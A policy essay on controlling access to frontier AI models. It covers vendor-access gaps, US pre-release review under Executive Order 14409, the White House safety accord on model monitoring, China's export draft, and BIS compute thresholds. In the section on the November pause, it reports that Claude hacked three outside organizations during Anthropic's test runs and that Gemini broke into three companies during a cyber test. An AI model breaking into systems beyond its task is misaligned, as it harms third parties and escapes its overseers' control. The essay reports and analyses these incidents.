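People whom Anthropic had not approved gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. Approving an organization in practice gives access to anyone who holds its credentials, including contractors the developer has never vetted. Several of Anthropic's later rules for the upper tiers address this route, though the incident may not have prompted them. These rules require organizations to limit access to a named team, use devices they control, and run background checks.

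Anthropic had also failed to keep the model secret before its launch. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak of a draft blog post to human error and a misconfigured publishing system. The leak gave outsiders a description of the model but no access to it.

The Fable design has a different weakness. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government ordered the June suspension over fears that users could circumvent the safeguards. Vetting Mythos customers more strictly would not have addressed that fear, which was about unvetted users.

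The safeguards also block legitimate users, and both companies warn that this may happen even to those they have approved. A defender who meets too many refusals may switch to another developer's less restricted model, and the first developer can then no longer see that work.

### Whether defenders gained time

Anthropic wrote in August that Glasswing had given defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar tools. The best evidence for this is that, by June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

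However, Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching these flaws as the new bottleneck. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI could find and exploit flaws faster than organizations could patch them. CyberScoop also reports that more than 2,100 vulnerabilities were patched in three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on a publicly available model. This supports giving defenders AI tools, but it does not support withholding the strongest model from others.

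The window was probably short. If Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag by six or seven months in cyber capability holds for Mythos Preview, people could download a comparable model by October or November 2026. During the window, defenders very likely repaired some serious flaws they would otherwise have missed. Whether attacks fell as a result is unknown and cannot be determined from the counts of flaws.

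### Who chooses the defenders

Selective access lets two private companies influence which security firms succeed. Axios called them "kingmakers" in June and reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so a competitor left off the list had reason to complain. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organizations added in June, so outsiders could not easily judge whether those choices were fair. Axios also said that selective access lets both companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

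OpenAI shares part of the objection. It wrote in April that it would not be "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," and promised objective criteria with as much automation as possible. An identity check fits that promise, but OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which requires the company to judge merit.

Anthropic replies that the short list was a beginning. It expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. Its October tiers partly address the complaint, since a small testing firm can now read the requirements and apply. Access to the top tier is still at the discretion of Anthropic and the US government. Somebody has to exercise that discretion when a model can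 break into critical systems, and the stronger complaint is that a refused applicant can appeal only to the company that refused it.

### The November pause and internal models

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. This is another gate for which Anthropic will judge the evidence itself. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

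Amodei also delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Some headlines confused this delay with the release pause, which has no end date. Amodei said he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring.

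A developer that pauses general release can still use the model internally, and its own tests can harm outsiders. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities. No customers were involved in either case. Limiting a model to internal use removes the risk that outsiders misuse it, but the model could still act on its own or someone could steal it.

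A company can use a strong internal model to build the next one while the public sees neither, which gives it an advantage that nobody else can check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei wants the law to go further by requiring risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve its successors. Two weeks is enough time to run tests on a new model, but probably not to fix a serious problem that the tests reveal.

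## Government review before release

In the programs described so far, the company that built a model also decided who could use it. In June 2026, the US government began taking part in that decision for models with strong hacking skills. The Trump administration had revoked its predecessor's AI order on its first day in office and had generally resisted new rules. It changed course after Mythos Preview and similar models arrived, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

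### Executive Order 14409

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of it concerns the defense of government networks. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a review of new models, with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is powerful enough to qualify for review.
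2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model."
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

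Every step is optional for the developer, and under a closing clause, officials cannot read section 3 as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The length of the review also changed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft, which Trump rejected, allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

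The order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, and the developer does not have to wait longer, whatever the government finds. The review therefore works more as a schedule than as a way to block release. The main restriction on access is the choice of partners, because an organization that officials won't clear does not get the model at that stage. The order does not specify how much time should pass between release to partners and release to the public.

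The review's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The 30-day period comes before a planned release, so a developer could use a model internally for a year without triggering it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 days may be too short to identify the risks.

The government also wants to use these models. Three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency waiting for a model has some reason to want it reviewed quickly.

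### GPT-5.6 and the cleared partners

Officials were involved in releases before the framework existed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to partners known to the government. Around the start of July, the public still had neither Anthropic's Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, and the blogger thezvi described an "ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. News outlets reported that month that officials were choosing who received new models. The White House denied that it approves releases.

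The best evidence on this dispute comes from a lawsuit that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed on September 1 to obtain records about the framework. It argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White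 House.

So officials cleared individual recipients, starting at least five weeks before the framework was finished. The list does not name the models, so readers cannot tell from it whether GPT-5.6's partners went through this process. The White House's denial may still be accurate, since clearing a model's first customers is different from approving its public release. But if a model has so far gone only to partners, whoever clears the partners controls nearly all outside access to it.

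### A framework that few have read

An official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the framework was ready by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published the seven-page document.

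On October 30, the Trump administration still refused to release information on the AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government argued that unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government could keep the text secret.

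Most public information about the framework's scope comes from people who spoke to reporters. The government asks to review closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, which in practice means those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Meta and SpaceX might fall outside the framework. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times).

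These exemptions are hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can undo the release of open weights. The US government has little power to make a Chinese company submit a model for testing, which doesn't explain the exemption for American companies. DeepSeek's own policy now requires more for an open-weight release than the US framework does.

There is good reason to keep the test itself secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass or fail it. This reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that targeted restrictions could protect details useful to attackers. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had political connections.

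Secrecy also favors the companies that attended the briefing. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wants the text published. A smaller company may have to decide whether to submit a model under rules it has not read. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that even a company in the program may not know beforehand whether its model meets the classified threshold, though it can ask.

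The government's civilian testing center, part of the Commerce Department, has little capacity. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. It has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the center money and influence. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings.

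### What a refusal would cost

Under the order, a developer can decline to submit a model, release it the next day and choose its own early customers without a fine or other penalty. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, Morrison Foerster advises clients that taking part has some advantages, including a say in who the trusted partners are and credibility with national security agencies.

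Companies face pressure to take part in the review even though it is officially voluntary. Industry executives told The Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later. A company that had declined would then have to explain why. TechTarget questions whether the review is voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts. Ropes & Gray expects broad participation to turn the voluntary program into a standard that others must meet.

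The government also has powers outside the order. It used one on June 12, when an export directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using the company's technology. Neither action punished a refusal to join the framework, which did not yet exist, but a developer considering refusal has to take both into account. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in the order against companies in conflict with the administration.

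The framework is legally voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic are less free to refuse than that word suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That slightly overstates it, because a license would give the developer published terms and, usually, a way to appeal. The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a company that refused without consequences, but outsiders could not identify one because the government does not disclose who takes part.

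### The September accord

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

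The accord covers more risks than the June order, including biological and chemical ones, and it applies during training. But it imposes no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes. Companies also do not have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Mark Zuckerberg, who runs one of the companies it is meant to restrain, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*).

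A follow-up meeting on December 3 added deadlines. By December 31, each company is to hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

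These deadlines make it easier to check whether companies are keeping to the accord, for example by having an auditor in January. But meeting them is not a condition for releasing a model. A company could launch a model the day after a damning audit, provided that its board committee had read the report and someone was fixing the problem. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law later. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

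### Amodei's proposal to block training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes a law that would let the government block risky training at frontier developers. The law would also require outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies. He opposes a general pause.

Requiring government approval before training, rather than before release, would let officials prevent the creation of a model that could leak or misbehave inside the company. The 30-day pre-release review addresses neither risk. However, officials would have weaker evidence, because they would have to predict the model's abilities from earlier models and the developer's plans instead of testing the model itself. Recent gains from better algorithms make such predictions harder, because the amount of compute used in training is now a less reliable guide to a model's abilities.

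David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that an industry leader wants rules its competitors will struggle to meet. It deserves some weight, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new company could not. Limiting the law to frontier developers would reduce the problem, because anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for an assessment. The present arrangement is open to the same charge, and competitors could at least read a statute.

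### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would control deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore keep selling hosted access to foreign customers, but would need permission to install the same restricted model in a data center abroad.

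The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If officials approve every application, the licensing will only add paperwork for companies like DeepSeek, but if they sometimes refuse, China will have a government check on open-weight releases that the United States lacks. Exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance while the final list is pending, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

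The two governments take nearly opposite approaches. The United States reviews closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, and exempts open weights. China would leave hosted access alone and control the transfers that it cannot reverse. China's approach better reflects the difference between hosting a model and giving others a copy. However, export controls apply when technology crosses a border, and a model can be just as dangerous at home. China's commerce ministry says the draft is partly meant to prevent misuse, but the controls would also help China keep valuable technology.

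### Licensing publication and free speech

If Congress required approval before anyone published weights, the law would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules against publishing without official permission.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before posting an encryption program's source code online. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled for him in 1999 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and that the rules gave officials too much discretion with too little court review. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new decision, so the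 1999 ruling is not binding on any court today.

Model weights are harder to defend as protected speech than source code is. Programmers write code that other programmers can read, but a training algorithm produces weights, and nobody can read billions of them for their meaning. On this view, a paper that describes a model is speech, and so is the code that trains it, but the weights are more like a machine part. The opposing argument is that researchers learn from weights by studying them with software, and that the First Amendment protects recordings even though people need a machine to play them.

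In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court held that a program that unlocked DVDs was speech, but that the government could restrict it because of what it did when someone ran it. Courts could plausibly treat weights the same way. That would give the government room to regulate dangerous abilities, though not to suppress a model because officials disliked its political answers.

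Defenders of licensing reply that the government may require approval even if weights are speech, as long as it follows strict procedures. The Supreme Court set these out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must go to court to stop a film and bears the burden of proof. Any ban before the ruling must be brief and have a fixed time limit, and the court must decide promptly.

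For model weights, this would mean a clear statutory standard and a short deadline. If the government had not sued by then, the developer could publish. The 30-day limit in the June order would fit such a system, but the unpublished framework would not, because a developer cannot contest a standard it has never seen. Judges could still examine classified test results in private.

The drawback of these protections is that a government win in court after the deadline would come too late to keep the weights private, while a month's delay usually does a developer limited harm. Under a licensing law, the government would therefore need enough skilled testers to finish on time, and the Commerce Department's center does not seem ready.

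## Limits on training compute

A government can limit compute by amount, for example by letting a foreign company have 500 chips but not 50,000. Model weights are usable only as a complete set, so a supplier either hands them over or keeps them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the amount of compute through export licenses. It replaced its rules in November 2026, mainly to cover Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

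### Five kinds of limit

Export controls on compute use five kinds of limit, often in combination:

- Chip performance. Exporters need a license for chips above a certain speed and can sell slower ones more freely.
- Quantity. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register held shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.
- Country. The same chip may need no license for Japan and be nearly impossible to license for Iran.
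- End user. In May guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters to seek licenses for companies based in China and other listed places, even when those companies operate elsewhere.
- Rented capacity. The user never owns a chip, and the limit applies to how much computing power it can use in someone else's data center.

A buyer can often get around a single limit. It can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, or have a subsidiary in another country place the order. If officials then restrict every company with a Chinese parent, the buyer can rent computing power instead. BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

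Chinese companies used this gap heavily. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity abroad would make up about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that capacity was in Southeast Asia. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation recalls that the White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand.

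### Measuring a chip

BIS measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines in its technical notes:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The factor of 2 is included because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The number of bits is the precision of the arithmetic. A 16-bit number carries more detail than an 8-bit one, but many chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast. Multiplying speed by precision gives such a chip the same score at either precision. If a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts.

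The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so it does not need to be doubled, and the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits, the chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into that class if it packs enough performance into a small area. Without this second rule, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by dividing one large chip into several small ones and selling them together.

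Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's theoretical peak performance. It leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two clusters with the same total TPP can train a model at different speeds. It is still convenient for officials because they can calculate it from a data sheet before a chip ships.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set worldwide limits in its last week, in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions. Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, remained largely unable to get them. All other countries, including India and Switzerland, were in the middle tier, where the chip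 caps applied. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists all three tiers.

| Route for a middle-tier country | Cap in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | 26.9 million per recipient per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licenses, after the government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 99,800 |
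| An approved data-center company | 633 million per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

A data-center company had to pass a government review and accept security requirements to get the largest allowance. Companies from top-tier countries could apply for a broader approval that let them build in most of the world, but they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside the top tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

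The caps for approved companies rose on a published schedule, every quarter through 2026. BIS set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It published three years of figures so that companies could plan, but left the figures after 2027 open for annual review.

The rule also required a license to send a closed model's weights abroad if the developer had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally deny licenses for countries outside the top tier. The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access or published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would have much reason to steal it. The threshold for that exemption would have risen as open models improved, and DeepSeek's comparison with open models shifts in the same way.

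The 10²⁶ threshold would also have become outdated. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so the company could have exported their weights without a license under this control. BIS had called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for ability and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. Before then, the chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), disputed the claim that the rule affected only frontier AI, because its quotas covered mainstream computing products regardless of their intended use. Allied governments also objected. In May, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. At the same time, BIS warned cloud companies that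 training models for Chinese firms could suggest a prohibited military use. Over the next 18 months, it set no general limit on rented compute.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced the replacement rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipments. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights.

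An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies based in Macau or the 22 embargoed countries, which include China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a license.

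BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a license for it even if the operator had no part in the original import. Rented compute is easier to take back than chips the recipient owns, because a provider can turn off access for a customer in Shanghai, whereas chips located there are hard to recover.

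It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. The bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over rented computing power, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS once thought it needed a new law. A cloud company that loses business could make that argument in court.

The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social networks, but the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption spares a large commercial use that poses little danger. However, the same chips can also train language models, so it is hard to verify from outside that a customer uses them only for recommendations.

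### Customer checks

Suppose a data center in Malaysia wants to buy 2,000 H100s and rent 900 of them, or about 14.2 million TPP, to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The seller needs a license. It also needs one if the customer is instead an independent Singapore startup that will use the 900 chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" the listed companies, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that this includes training or supplying models for them.

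To find such customers, a chip supplier has to ask the data center how it checks its customers and whether anyone in the listed places directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The supplier keeps records of the answers. It also has to warn the buyer that switching to a restricted use later will require a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

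If a data center refuses to answer a supplier's questions or cannot, the law presumes that the supplier knew about a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and WilmerHale. National Law Review and Jones Day describe silence more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The stricter reading would make it easier to punish a supplier that shipped anyway. On either reading, a careful supplier will not sell to a data center that won't say who its customers are.

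This leaves much of the enforcement to private companies, which are better placed to do it than a bureau in Washington. But their checks are only as reliable as public ownership records. A Chinese company can rent compute through a shell company whose owners are hard to trace, and Fedasiuk thinks Brazil's loose disclosure rules help explain why the rule singles out Brazil. He expects the measure's effectiveness to depend on enforcement.

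### Added countries and existing customers

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Officials decide on each license individually, and consider how well the country runs its own export controls and how far it cooperates with BIS. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

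Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for entities that the US government has already approved. The other law firms' summaries mention only the five countries, possibly because most of the Middle East already needed licenses before 2025. (The United States has negotiated separate chip agreements with Gulf states.)

BIS can add more countries later. It will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that penalties could include import restrictions and blacklisting. Countries in the group therefore have a reason to police their own data centers.

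Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions." The threat works because data centers need new chips every few years, and an operator that defies BIS may be unable to buy them. But WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition such an operator would be violating.

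A customer that already rents a cluster of 50,000 H100s could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the ninety days before the deadline, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. It would keep the resulting model whatever BIS decided about the license.

BIS argues that some of this renting was illegal all along. A 2023 rule barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says the rule always covered a data center where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this interpretation will surprise many companies that thought they were complying. Morrison Foerster calls the position contestable, and it is harder to defend because BIS did not state it in 2023.

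### What the threshold allows

A data center can provide at most 757 H100s to the listed companies without crossing the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, because each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. TechCrunch estimated about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At 16-bit precision, 758 H100s have a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They never reach that speed in training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that a developer gets is called utilization, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. At that rate, the cluster would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds).

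A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need 43 such periods, or more than ten years. By then the chips would be obsolete and probably broken. The table shows how the result changes under different values of the two assumptions.

| Precision | Utilization | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 14.1 years |
| 16-bit | 40% | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 10.6 years |
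| 16-bit | 50% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 years |
| 8-bit | 30% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 years |
| 8-bit | 40% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 years |
| 8-bit | 50% | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |

Precision matters more than utilization because halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Newer chips also offer 4-bit arithmetic, which could halve training times again if a developer could train at that precision without degrading the model. Even so, no plausible combination of precision and utilization would let a 90-day run at the threshold reach 10²⁶ operations.

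CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* associates 10²⁵ operations with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models in 2023 and 2024. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold would perform that many operations in just under 13 months.

### Better algorithms

These figures assume that training a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that each year developers need about a sixth as much compute to train a model of the same ability.

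If that rate continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in November 2026 will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. By about the end of 2028, a cluster at an unchanged threshold could train the model in 90 days, which it could not do in November 2026. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, this would happen in the spring of 2030.

The starting point may already be too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute to train. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that December that algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in ability. If a frontier model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a cluster at the threshold needs a little over three years to train it instead of ten.

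However, a Chinese company does not automatically get each improvement when an American company finds it. Some improvements are trade secrets, and others may help only on large clusters. Finding new ones also takes many experiments, and Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for that research. A company with only 757 chips would therefore be slower to find the improvements it needs to manage with so few.

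### Splitting the work

A customer could also avoid the threshold by renting from several providers at once, because it applies to a data center or a linked group of them, not to the customer's total. Ten unrelated providers could each supply 757 H100s without a license, and together those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 13 months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. Chips from 43 such providers would take 90 days.

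Splitting a single training run across providers is difficult. The chips have to exchange updates constantly, and connections between distant data centers are far slower than those inside one building, so utilization would drop. If the customer connected the sites closely enough to train as one cluster, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centers. But each provider would see only its own share, and checks on who owns the customer would not reveal what it rents elsewhere.

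Much of a developer's work does not require one big cluster. Separate groups of chips can run experiments, serve users, or generate practice answers for reinforcement learning, with little communication between them. The threshold does least to limit these uses, which account for a growing share of compute spending. BIS could close much of the gap by having providers report large rentals by customers from the listed places, including rentals below the threshold, and adding up the totals itself.

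### The case for a fixed limit

One argument for a fixed number is that exceeding it triggers a review, not a ban. Officials can approve a data center that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese carmaker and refuse one that rents them to a military contractor. A low threshold makes sense for that purpose because it only determines which applications officials review.

With a numerical limit on compute, companies can also tell whether the limit applies to them before they build anything. Controls based on what a model can do have to wait until the model exists and can be tested. By the time testers found a dangerous ability, the developer would have the weights and no longer need that training compute. Chips can be counted in advance, which is useful even if the count predicts ability imperfectly.

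Better algorithms also help developers with more compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2,200 times the threshold amount of compute. A company limited to 757 H100s may eventually build a model as good as today's best, but its competitors will have used the same methods on far larger clusters.

This defense works if the aim is to keep China behind, but not if it is to prevent a particular danger, such as a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, because that model is no less dangerous when better ones exist. To keep preventing such a danger despite sixfold annual gains, BIS would have to lower the threshold to about 126 H100s in November 2027 and 21 a year later. At that level it would be licensing small businesses and university departments, and some of them could buy the chips secondhand.

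The AI Diffusion Rule's caps rose over time because BIS wanted recipients to stay about a year behind the frontier. A cap meant to prevent a particular ability would have to fall over time. The 12 million threshold is fixed, so BIS will have to revise it fairly often. Public commenters have until January 19, 2027, to ask which of the two aims it serves.

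## The argument that partial access makes later refusals harder

Critics of any staged scheme can argue that, at every gate, a supplier that has already granted some access will find it harder to refuse more. For example, BIS can publish a limit on rented chips and still give in when a data center asks to exceed it.

### A comparison between two histories

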